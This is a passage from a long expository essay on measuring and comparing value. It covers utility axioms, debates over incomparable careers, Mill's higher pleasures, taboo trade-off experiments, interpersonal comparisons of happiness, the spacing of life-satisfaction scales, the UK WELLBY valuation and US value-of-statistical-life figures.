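These numbers predict a choice we haven't yet offered her. A coin toss between the orchestra and the office has an average utility of (100 + 40) ÷ 2 = 70, so she should be indifferent between the toss and the teaching post. If she isn't, her preferences break one of the axioms and the numbers don't represent them.

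If we had set the orchestra at 20 and the shop at 10, teaching would have come out at 17 and the office at 14. Teaching would still be halfway between the office and the orchestra, but its utility would no longer be 1.75 times the office's. The utilities therefore form an interval scale, like Celsius.

The utilities also measure only what Nora prefers. Teaching may score 70 partly because she dreads ending up in the shop. A student who would enjoy each job exactly as much as Nora would, but who minds risk less, might give it 50. A man who wants to drink himself to death also has utilities, provided his preferences are consistent. Utilities would measure amounts of goodness only if people's preferences between lotteries matched how good the outcomes are for them, and the theorem does not show that they do.

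The independence axiom also causes trouble in ethics. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two equally ill patients, and is indifferent about which gets it. The axiom implies that she should also be indifferent between choosing a patient herself and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer. A defender of the axiom can treat "gets the drug after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "gets the drug". But if we may redescribe the outcomes whenever a choice breaks an axiom, no choice could ever count against the theory.

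### Two careers and a ten-dollar rise

The best-known argument against completeness comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 imagined someone who could succeed either in law or as a clarinettist. It is hard to call one of these careers better. In a later version by the American philosopher Ruth Chang, the clarinettist gets a rise of ten dollars. The argument runs as follows:

1. The music career is neither better nor worse than the legal one.
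2. The music career with the extra ten dollars is better than the music career without it.
3. The music career with the extra ten dollars is still not better than the legal one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. If both careers scored 50, raising music's score by 0.01 would settle the choice in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a similar argument about preferences to the 1950s.

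Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. On his view, a person has good reason to choose either, so either choice is justified.

Chang (1997) accepts the four steps but denies that comparison has failed. In her thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, she argues that we can always compare things that have value, but in more ways than people suppose. Two options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She asks us to compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor. Chang thinks one small step along the series can't make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable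 before. Working back up the series, she concludes that we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo too.

Chang's series of small steps resembles a familiar fallacy, which reasons that because losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, losing all his hair can't either. Small steps may likewise add up to incomparability, so the series does not establish that parity exists.

The British philosopher John Broome thinks the argument about careers, like the puzzle about baldness, arises because "better than" is vague. In his view, it may be neither true nor false that the music career is better, and we mistakenly conclude that it is false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) likewise objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

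Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. He relied on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that the second option is better than the first, but not false that the first is better than the second, then the first is better. A counterexample refutes this plausible principle. Suppose a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze, without the crown, is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By Broome's principle the statue is heavier, so some of the crown must already be part of it, which contradicts the supposition that this is indeterminate. Vagueness may still explain Raz's example, but it doesn't rule out incomparability elsewhere.

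### The case that everything can be ranked

The counterexample comes from Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), who share Broome's conclusion. In *The case for comparability*, they argue from how people use comparative words. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we infer at once that Kyle's is better. That inference would be a mistake if the two papers could be incomparable, but it seems faultless. It seems just as good with "funny", "healthy" or a made-up adjective.

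Their other main argument begins with the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. They then imagine a series of music careers in which the pay rises ten dollars at a time, from almost nothing to a fortune. If Raz is right, for each rise there should be some legal career that is incomparable with the music career both before and after it. At one of these rises, the music career changes from not good to good. If the legal career for that rise is good, it is better than the music career before the rise, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the music career after the rise. So it is comparable with one of them after all.

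The argument works for "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best" as well as for "good". A defender of incomparability could accept that two incomparable things are never on opposite sides of the line between good and not good, but each of the other phrases adds another such line, and together they leave hardly any room for incomparability.

Dorr and colleagues explain the careers example by vagueness. When people say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, they mean that he isn't definitely one or the other. Similarly, people who say that neither career is better may mean that neither is definitely better. People also use "equally good" loosely. When the head of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would have put one of them ahead.

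A drawback of this view is that it implies a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from comparability, and grant that opponents may treat these as reasons to reject it. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the argument about good careers and maintains that incomparability is possible.

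Dorr and colleagues are persuasive about what "better" means in English, but their view does little to help anyone measure careers. It implies that a career in music must be better than, worse than, or equal to one in law, but it gives no way to find out which, so an index can't use the ranking.

### Choosing without a ranking

A person who can't rank her options still has to choose, and her choices may leave her worse off. Suppose a woman has the music career with the extra ten dollars. She swaps it for the legal career, which is no worse. Later she swaps that for the music career without the ten dollars, which is no worse than the legal one. Each swap seemed reasonable, but she has ended up with the career she started with and ten dollars less.

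Broome answers that someone who gave up the better music career for law has made up her mind, so she shouldn't now take a worse music career unless she disowns that decision. Chang thinks that a person who commits herself to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stick to it. Both answers fit careers well, because a career usually goes better for someone who stays in it, but they fit governments less well, because a new minister may have made no such commitment.

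The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a stranger problem in 2010. A coin will decide the woman's career, and she can choose between two arrangements:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | Music and $10 | Law and $10 |
| Without the bonus | Law | Music |

Both arrangements give her an even chance of each career, and one adds ten dollars, so Hare thinks she should take the money. But depending on how the coin lands, she gets either music and ten dollars instead of law, or law and ten dollars instead of music, and neither is better than what it replaces. If Hare is right, it can be reasonable to prefer one gamble to another even though it doesn't give a better result on either side of the coin.

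### A chain of pains

Consistency has fewer critics than completeness, but the American philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject it. In examples like theirs, two years of slightly milder agony seem worse than one year of agony, and four years of pain slightly milder than that seem worse still. If we go on in this way, we reach an enormously long life with a mild headache. Each step seems to make things worse, yet many people would prefer the headache to the year of agony.

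We can avoid the circle by accepting that enough years of headache are worse than the agony. Or we can hold that, at some step, making the pain slightly milder outweighs any increase in how long it lasts. Neither option is attractive, but Dorr and colleagues, like most philosophers who have discussed the examples, think giving up consistency is worse. They seem right, because if the headache is better than the agony, the agony is better than some third option, and that option is better than the headache, we can no longer use "better" to decide what to choose.

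### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures outrank others regardless of amount. Bentham had said that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin was as valuable as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He would call one pleasure higher than another if people who knew both would not give it up for "any quantity" of the other. He thought such people would prefer the pleasures of the intellect, feelings and imagination in this way.

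An obvious difficulty with Mill's test is that plenty of people who know both Shakespeare and card games play cards most evenings. Mill replied that people may lose their capacity for higher pleasures, or choose the nearer pleasure out of weakness. Both happen, but if we disqualify every judge who chooses cards, the test can only favor Shakespeare.

Even if the judges all agreed, we would need to know how strongly they ranked one good above the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Griffin distinguished two possibilities. One good "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Under "discontinuity", enough of the first good is worth more than any amount of the second, but a smaller amount may not be.

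The weaker claim is compatible with a single scale. Suppose the value of a person's life is *h* + *l*/(1 + *l*), where *h* is the number of evenings she spends watching Shakespeare and *l* is the number of years she spends playing cards. One year of cards is then worth 0.5, nine years are worth 0.9 and ninety-nine years are worth 0.99. No number of years is worth as much as one evening of Shakespeare, because *l*/(1 + *l*) is always less than 1. But she might well prefer a year of cards to a minute of Shakespeare.

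Trumping is much harder to believe once we allow for risk. If Shakespeare trumped cards even when it was uncertain, a person should give up a contented lifetime of card games for a one-in-a-billion chance of an evening at *King Lear*, with nothing if she lost. That preference would violate the continuity axiom, and hardly anyone who loves Shakespeare would make the trade. Mill's followers can defend the weaker claim instead, but they face a version of the chain of pains. Many pleasures fall between Shakespeare and cards, each only slightly lower in quality than the last, such as a good thriller and then a mediocre one. At some point there must be a slight drop in quality that no quantity can make up for.

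### Refusing to put a price on friendship

Mill's judges refuse to trade because they have compared the two pleasures and found one far better. Raz thought some people are right to refuse even to compare. If a stranger offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month, the man will probably be indignant. Raz thought the man's refusal to compare companionship with money is part of what makes him capable of companionship. Someone who regards his marriage as having a price may live well in other ways, but he can't have that kind of relationship. Raz did not think the man's indignation shows that companionship is worth more than money, because then everyone who put money first would be acting against reason, and he did not believe that.

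The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly argued that it often makes no sense to compare the overall values of two goods. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. On Anderson's account, she should ask what she owes to her mother and to her friend, rather than which relationship has more value. Anderson also thought it foolish and boring to try to rank every work of art.

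Chang replied that people sometimes have to make comparisons that are usually pointless, as when a museum has room for only one more painting. She also objected that Raz makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, so that companionship and money would be incommensurable only for people who take part in the relevant conventions.

Raz's argument has another weakness. Even if a man can't be a good husband unless he believes that companionship and money can't be compared, that belief could still be false. People also spend money to visit friends, and some move away from their friends for better pay. Raz can rightly say that paying a train fare to see a friend is different from selling the friendship, but a person who thinks one visit is worth the fare and another isn't has still compared companionship with money.

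### Experiments on forbidden comparisons

Psychologists have tested how strongly people object to such comparisons. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people asked what their children or friendships are worth in money find the question offensive as well as difficult. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, drew on Raz's idea and predicted that people would condemn anyone who even thought about such a trade for long.

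In one experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified four clear factions: libertarians, conservatives, liberals and Marxist socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine that the researchers expected to offend, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. The libertarians were hardly bothered by either. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer against a proposed market in adoption rights if they had just read the list of offensive purchases. Among liberals, willingness rose from 4.35 to 5.68.

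In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. Some read that he could pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or spend the million dollars on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Others read that he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. The researchers also varied what Robert decided, and whether he decided easily or after long thought. Average outrage at his decision, on the same scale, was:

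| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny, not the million dollars | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The million dollars, not Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny, not the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy, not Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him for taking his time when the choice was between a child and money, even if he saved the child. This is good evidence that many people treat the act of comparing as a moral failing, as we would expect from Raz's account.

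The participants had little doubt that Robert should save Johnny, so they had ranked a life above a sum of money. Their dislike of his hesitation is therefore not evidence that the two are incomparable. If anything, they spoke as though no sum of money could outweigh a life, but they don't live by that themselves if they ever accept the small risk of dying on a drive to a shop to save a few dollars. The story also obscures what the money could do. Better equipment and better doctors save children too, but the story doesn't name any of those children.

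Other results suggest that the experiments are better evidence about people than about value. In the first experiment, reactions depended on politics. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade they had called unthinkable once somebody presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. People may stop being outraged when "a million dollars" is described as "other patients", even though the facts may be the same. Still, people's reactions matter in practice. A hospital that published a price for each child might lose its patients' trust even if its sums were correct, and its managers should take that loss into account.

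### What partial comparison leaves standing

If some goods are only partly comparable, nobody can give every policy a single correct score, so Bentham's legislator could not always complete his calculation. Most of the case for counting would still hold, though, because it relies on large differences between similar benefits. Ord's choice between helping one blind person and helping 2,000 doesn't require a common scale for different kinds of good. GiveWell's comparison of two children's lives with eight children's feet is much closer to Raz's comparison of careers in music and law, and we should not expect a small change in the numbers to settle it.

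Sen's partial ranking was designed for such cases. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz notes that even incommensurable items might have a more complex numerical representation, such as a list of several numbers for each one. A minister could then follow another of Sen's proposals and choose any option that is not worse than any of the others. The minister would exclude bad policies without claiming to have found the best one. On Chang's view, the minister can justify the choice only if the remaining options are at least on a par.

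Incommensurability would support Leavis's refusal to rank an Indian village against an English suburb by income alone, but it would help him less than he might have hoped. The careers in Raz's example, law and playing the clarinet, are hard to rank only because both are successful. If the clarinettist earned too little to eat, most people would easily choose law, so a large enough difference in living standards can decide between very different lives.

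Raz, Chang and Broome all expect a person to hesitate between the two careers and to keep hesitating after a ten-dollar rise, so observing hesitation cannot show which of them is right. But researchers could measure how far the hesitation extends by raising the clarinettist's salary until well-informed people agreed that music was better, then lowering it until they agreed that law was. If the two salaries were close together, a single scale would do little harm. If they were $50,000 apart, an accurate index would give each career a range and leave careers with overlapping ranges unranked. Further information might narrow the gap, which would show that ignorance had caused some of the hesitation. If the gap stayed wide however much people learned, philosophers would still care whether one career was in fact better, but a careers adviser could not use the answer.

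## Can happiness be compared and added across people?

Unlike a careers adviser, who compares options for one person, a government has to compare gains to different people. Nora's utility of 70 for teaching can't be used for this, because it only places teaching between her own best and worst careers. Another student's 70 is set between his own best and worst, so the two numbers could stand for very different amounts of satisfaction.

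### Robbins and the Brahmin

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that no science could compare people's happiness, writing that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Some economists had argued that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total satisfaction, because the rich man would hardly miss it. Robbins replied that we can observe which of two things each man prefers, but not whose satisfaction is greater.

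Robbins explained how he came to this view in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938. He had read about an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's system to a Brahmin. The Brahmin said it could not be right, since he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin but could not see how to prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical principle that economists had been presenting as a finding.

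Robbins thought the practical consequences were slight. An economist could still recommend helping the poor if she acknowledged the assumption. He also thought economists could go on calculating national income as long as they remembered that the total depends on conventions.

His argument may prove too much. If we can't compare two people's satisfactions because we can't see into their minds, it is hard to see how we know other people feel anything at all. A nurse who treats a man with a crushed hand before a man with a splinter is comparing their pain, and she is surely right. But a government that adds up people's gains needs more than her ranking of the two injuries. It needs something like the number of splinters that would equal the crushed hand.

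### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi proved that, on certain assumptions, anyone judging for a whole society has to add. The theorem assumes three things:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person *i* has a utility *u*ᵢ.
2. Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms, so society has a utility *W*.
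3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

It follows that *W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*, where every weight *a*ᵢ is positive.

Under the third assumption, society's utility depends only on the individual utilities. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 80 and 20, and another gives them 40 and 60. A coin toss between the policies gives the first person a utility of 60 and the second 40, because each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two policies. Society's utility for the toss must also be the average of its utilities for the two policies. A rule that calculates society's utility from individual utilities and always preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

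Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. Suppose a council can build a music school or a sports hall. Nora's utilities for them are 70 and 50, and her brother Sam's are 40 and 65. With equal weights, the sports hall wins by 115 to 110. But the unit of Nora's scale is arbitrary, so we could just as well double her utilities to 140 and 100. The music school would then win by 180 to 165, though neither of them has changed their mind. Moving her zero would not change the winner, since it adds the same number to both totals. To add utilities for a fixed group of people, we therefore need a common unit but not a common zero.

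*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the original theorem lets some people count for more than others unless we add an assumption of equality. But equal weights are meaningless unless everyone's happiness is measured in the same units. We could give everyone the same range, with 0 for their worst outcome and 100 for their best, but that would be a decision to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, which the Brahmin would reject. Harsanyi suggested imagining ourselves in each person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing, though Robbins would have called the result a guess. People do this all the time, and it probably works better for a brother than for a stranger in another country.

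The assumptions can also be disputed. The second includes the independence axiom, so anyone who wanted the doctor to toss a coin between her two patients will reject it. And since utilities measure preferences, their sum may not measure total well-being.

### Asking people for a number

While most economists avoided the question, psychologists went on asking people how they felt. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* dates economists' renewed interest to the 1970s. A typical survey question is now "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer, and Finland came first in 2023 with 7.8.

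An average of this kind is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale are roughly equal steps in satisfaction, and different people use the numbers in roughly the same way. Either assumption can fail without the other. The step from 3 to 4 might be twice as big as the step from 7 to 8 for everyone, or each person might space the numbers evenly but one person's 6 could mean the same satisfaction as another's 8.

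### Bond and Lang's reversals

The American economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang attacked the first assumption. An invented case shows the basic difficulty. In group A, half the people say they are "very happy" and the other half say they are "not too happy". Everyone in group B chooses the middle answer, "pretty happy". We score the bottom answer 0 and the top answer 10.

| Score for "pretty happy" | Average of group A | Average of group B | Happier group |
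|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | B |

The answers show only that "pretty happy" is somewhere between the other two, so they fit all three rows equally well.

Real groups overlap much more than this, but Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that the problem almost always remains. Happiness is continuous, so each answer covers a range of feelings. Researchers usually assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve and estimate its average and spread from the answers. If the spreads differ at all, the two curves cross, and some rescaling of happiness that keeps everyone in the same order will reverse which group has the higher average.

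In an example from Bond and Lang's 2016 draft, 20 per cent of one group are very happy, 60 per cent pretty happy and 20 per cent not too happy. In a second group the figures are 28, 53 and 19, so the second group seems happier. If happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and the boundaries between answers are set at 0 and 1, the averages are 0.50 and 0.60. But happiness is also more spread out in the second group, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59, and its unhappiest 13 per cent are less happy than the unhappiest 13 per cent of the first.

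Now suppose that differences at the unhappy end are larger than the bell curve implies. Bond and Lang replace each happiness level *X* with −e^(−*cX*), which stretches the bottom of the scale and squeezes the top, more so as *c* grows. If *X* had average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the new average is −e^(−*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2), so a wider spread lowers it. In their example, the first group becomes the happier one when *c* exceeds about 1.75. It isn't absurd to suppose that happiness is distributed this way, nearly as lopsided as American incomes but with the long tail among the miserable instead of the rich.

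Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings in a 2018 appendix, including those on marriage, children and disability. None of them held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One was the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that people in a country may get richer without getting happier. American answers from 1973 to 2006 fit the paradox, but they also became less spread out as incomes rose. If the bottom of the scale is stretched far enough, Americans did get happier, but the rise is statistically significant only if the scale is stretched a good deal more.

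Researchers could compare medians, which keep their order under any rescaling. But a policy that helped only the unhappiest tenth would not change the median, and medians for different groups can't be added.

Bond and Lang are right that the order of the answers does not show which group is happier on average. Whether this matters depends on how uneven the steps between answers are. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a reply from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, argues that we should ask how close the scales come to equal steps, because small departures may make no practical difference.

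### What people do after they answer

One kind of evidence is what people do later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for 20 to 34 years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, and the researchers looked at who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital within the next year.

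They predicted each event in two ways, from the single rating and from a set of facts such as income, education, marital status and number of children. The rating did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by very little. For British job changes, the rating explained 4.4 per cent of the variation and the facts explained 2.0 per cent. For German house moves, the figures were 9.1 and 8.9 per cent. The facts did better for Australian house moves and for hospital stays in Britain and Australia.

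In all four areas of life, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave, and the graphs were close to straight lines. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow use a reliable numerical scale for their feelings.

The results do show that the ratings carry information, because numbers picked at random, or to please the interviewer, would not predict who leaves a job. But the results don't show that the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose 10 per cent of people who rate their job 8 leave within a year, 20 per cent of those who rate it 6, and 30 per cent of those who rate it 4, which makes a straight line. Dissatisfaction might be 1, 2 and 3 units at those ratings, with each extra unit adding ten percentage points to the chance of leaving. Or it might be 1, 2 and 4 units, with each *doubling* adding ten points. The survey results would be the same either way. Bond and Lang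 note that pupils with higher test scores go on to earn more, yet nobody thinks this makes the gap between 50 and 60 marks equal to the gap between 80 and 90.

Kaiser and Oswald found similar lines in three countries and four areas of life, which is some evidence against the idea that two curves are cancelling out, since that would be unlikely to happen so often. But the curves would cancel out everywhere if people generally respond to proportional changes in how they feel.

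The study also can't show that different people mean the same thing by the same number. Its main analysis compares each person's ratings over time, so that habitually gloomy answers don't distort the result. A man who always rates his job between 2 and 4 and a woman who always rates hers between 7 and 9 could both quit when their ratings drop, and we still wouldn't know which of them was more satisfied.

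### How evenly people space the numbers

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tried to observe the spacing directly. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to arrange the numbers along a line so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. The numbers started in random positions so that nobody could produce equal gaps by leaving them where they were. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale on which a single gap covers the whole range.

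The average score was about 0.17, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. Around 36 per cent said they had meant the gaps to be equal. In another test, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which produced a score of about 0.14. So people seem to space the numbers somewhat unevenly.

Neither test measures feelings directly. The height test shows how people use numbers for something that already has a unit. The first test shows how far apart people think 3 and 4 are, but a person can move a marker along a line even if her satisfaction doesn't come in amounts. The tests will therefore not persuade someone who agrees with Robbins. But if satisfaction does come in amounts, they make Bond and Lang's more extreme rescalings seem unlikely.

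Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the analyses in 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals (about 28,500 estimates) and 16 papers on subjects such as trust and attitudes to risk (another 23,000). For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven spacing that would overturn it. The table gives their results for well-being. A spacing counts as plausible if its score is about 0.2 or lower.

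| | Plausible spacings | Any spacing that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that can change sign | 25% | 60% |
| Significant main results that can lose significance | 15% | 24% |

Most of the estimates that could change sign were already weak. Among the papers' main results, almost none that were significant at the 5 per cent level changed sign under a plausible spacing. Uneven spacing is therefore unlikely to explain a careful study's finding that unemployment makes people less satisfied. But about 85 per cent of the main results that were only just significant could lose their significance. Well-being surveys were not unusually fragile, since 41 per cent of well-being estimates in the top five journals could change sign under some spacing, compared with 58 per cent of estimates for trust.

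The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. Kaiser and Lepinteur illustrate this with answers from 1.2 million Americans. Assuming equal steps between points on the scale, being unemployed lowered people's rating of their lives by 1.647 times as much as a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income raised it. To make up for unemployment, a person on the median income of $54,000 would therefore need about $226,000 more a year ($54,000 × (e^1.647 − 1)). Under plausible spacings, the amount ranges from $186,000 to $312,000.

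### Whether your 6 is my 6

The second assumption, that different people use the scale in the same way, has done worse in tests. Bond and Lang tested it wherever their data allowed, assuming that happiness follows one of their curves, and rejected it every time. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers questions that, like anchoring vignettes, should have the same answer for everyone. The answers varied substantially, partly with the respondents' characteristics. Adjusting for these differences changed some standard findings about well-being.

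Kaiser and Lepinteur, by contrast, found that age, sex and income barely predicted how unevenly a person spaces the numbers. The two results are compatible, because a person can space the numbers evenly and still use only part of the scale. Suppose two women's lives improve by the same amount. One uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 and reports a gain of 1 point. The other never goes below 4 or above 8, so she reports a gain of 0.4. Anyone who adds up their answers will count the second woman's gain as less than half the first's.

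In a randomised trial this matters less, since both groups should contain about the same mix of people. It matters more when a government compares a trial among pensioners in Wales with one among teenagers in London. Even a perfect adjustment would not deal with adaptation to deprivation, because a woman who has learned to expect little may report her satisfaction accurately.

### What a WELLBY is worth

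The British government already does this kind of adding. Its unit, the WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the low figure comes from the Treasury's value for a QALY and the high one from estimates of how income affects life satisfaction. A policy that raises people's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth £2,600 per person in each year (0.2 × £13,000).

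HM Treasury acknowledges in its guidance that studies of this kind treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, and treat a point as worth the same to everybody. It also recommends trying more than one valuation. In one of its examples, sewage flooding inside a home is valued at £145,220 per property using WELLBYs, and at £101,500 using what customers say they would pay to reduce the risk. In June 2026 an MP asked whether the Treasury would update the guidance. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that the government's new appraisal manual reaffirmed the importance of well-being, but she did not promise to update the guidance.

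Suppose a minister can afford only one of two programmes. The first would move 1,000 people from 3 to 4 for a year, and the second would move 1,200 people from 7 to 8. The table shows the value of each programme, first with all steps on the scale equal, and then with steps that grow or shrink evenly along the scale but still add up to 10.

| Size of the steps | First programme | Second programme |
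|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1,000 × £13,000 = £13.0 million | 1,200 × £13,000 = £15.6 million |
| Shrinking from 1.45 at the bottom to 0.55 at the top | 1,000 × 1.15 × £13,000 = £15.0 million | 1,200 × 0.75 × £13,000 = £11.7 million |
| Growing from 0.55 at the bottom to 1.45 at the top | 1,000 × 0.85 × £13,000 = £11.1 million | 1,200 × 1.25 × £13,000 = £19.5 million |

The second programme comes out ahead if the steps are equal, but behind if they shrink towards the top. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, both sets of unequal steps score about 0.10, which is more even than the average person's own spacing. The £13,000 might also change if the Treasury recalculated it with unequal steps, but that would multiply both programmes' values by the same amount, so their order would stay the same. If the second programme helped 3,000 people, it would come out ahead in every row.

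A minister might also favour the first programme because she thinks helping people with bad lives matters more, even if the steps are equal. She could then give the step from 3 to 4 a weight of 1.15 and the step from 7 to 8 a weight of 0.75, which would produce the figures in the second row. Bond and Lang note that their results can also be read as showing how far a conclusion depends on the weight a society gives to its unhappiest members. A colleague who thinks all gains in happiness count equally, but that the lower steps are bigger, would reach the same total. The two disagree about whether the extra weight reflects the size of the steps or a judgement about fairness, but the survey answers are the same either way.

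## Should policy put a price on saving a life?

The British Treasury prices a point of satisfaction at £13,000, and American agencies put a price on preventing a death. Robinson recounts in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that President Reagan told the agencies in 1981 to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations, and that later presidents of both parties have kept the requirement. Cost-benefit analysis converts a policy's good and bad effects into money and compares the totals, so an agency comparing the cost of a filter with the deaths it would prevent needs a dollar figure for those deaths.

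### Where the figure comes from

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the figure with an example. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying in the next year, and would pay $100 on average to eliminate it. Removing the risk would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Nobody knows whose death the money would prevent. EPA points out that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and it is also not an amount for which someone would give up their own life.

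Many estimates of the value of saving a life come from wages. If roofers face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more than similar workers in safer jobs, they accept $10 million per expected death. The American economist W. Kip Viscusi produced much of this evidence. Economists also study what people pay for safer cars and bicycle helmets, and ask people directly in surveys, according to Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They cite a review of 277 such studies from 49 countries.

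Both methods have weaknesses. A roofer who doesn't know the risk, or who had no other job offer, reveals little about how he values his safety. In surveys, people's answers vary too little with the size of the risk, as GiveWell found with its imaginary vaccine. If people would pay $100 whether the risk falls by 1 or by 2 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life comes out at $10 million or $5 million, depending on which reduction the economist asked about.

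The agencies have nevertheless settled on similar figures. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million in 2025 dollars. The transport department uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) attributes the rise to prices and real incomes. EPA's figure has been about $11.7 million. An agency normally applies one value to everybody, but in 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing weak evidence and "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits" (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026).

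### The prices that decisions imply

Viscusi and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who headed OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, under President Obama, argue that governments put a price on lives whether they admit it or not. Suppose a government rejects a safety rule that would cost $200 million and prevent 100 deaths. It has treated preventing a death as worth less than $2 million. If it then adopts a rule that costs $500 million and prevents ten deaths, it is spending $50 million for each death prevented. Adopting the first rule instead of the second would have prevented 90 more deaths and cost $300 million less.

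In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving money to the most cost-effective safety measures. The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling replied that most of the environmental measures on their list had never come into force, so there was no spending on them to redirect. The estimate is therefore unreliable, but the reasoning behind it still applies to any two measures a government could choose between.

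This argument holds only if the deaths are alike in the ways that matter. A legislature may deliberately spend more per life saved to protect children from a neighbour's chemicals than to protect motorcyclists from their own speed. The two implied prices will then differ without anyone having made a mistake.

Sunstein also appeals to people's own choices. If people would pay at most $100 to remove a risk, a rule that makes them pay $150 to remove it leaves them worse off by their own standards. The argument works well for a drinking-water rule that households pay for through their bills. Sunstein grants that it is harder to apply when one group pays and another benefits, as is usual with air pollution.

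### Whether the poor count for less

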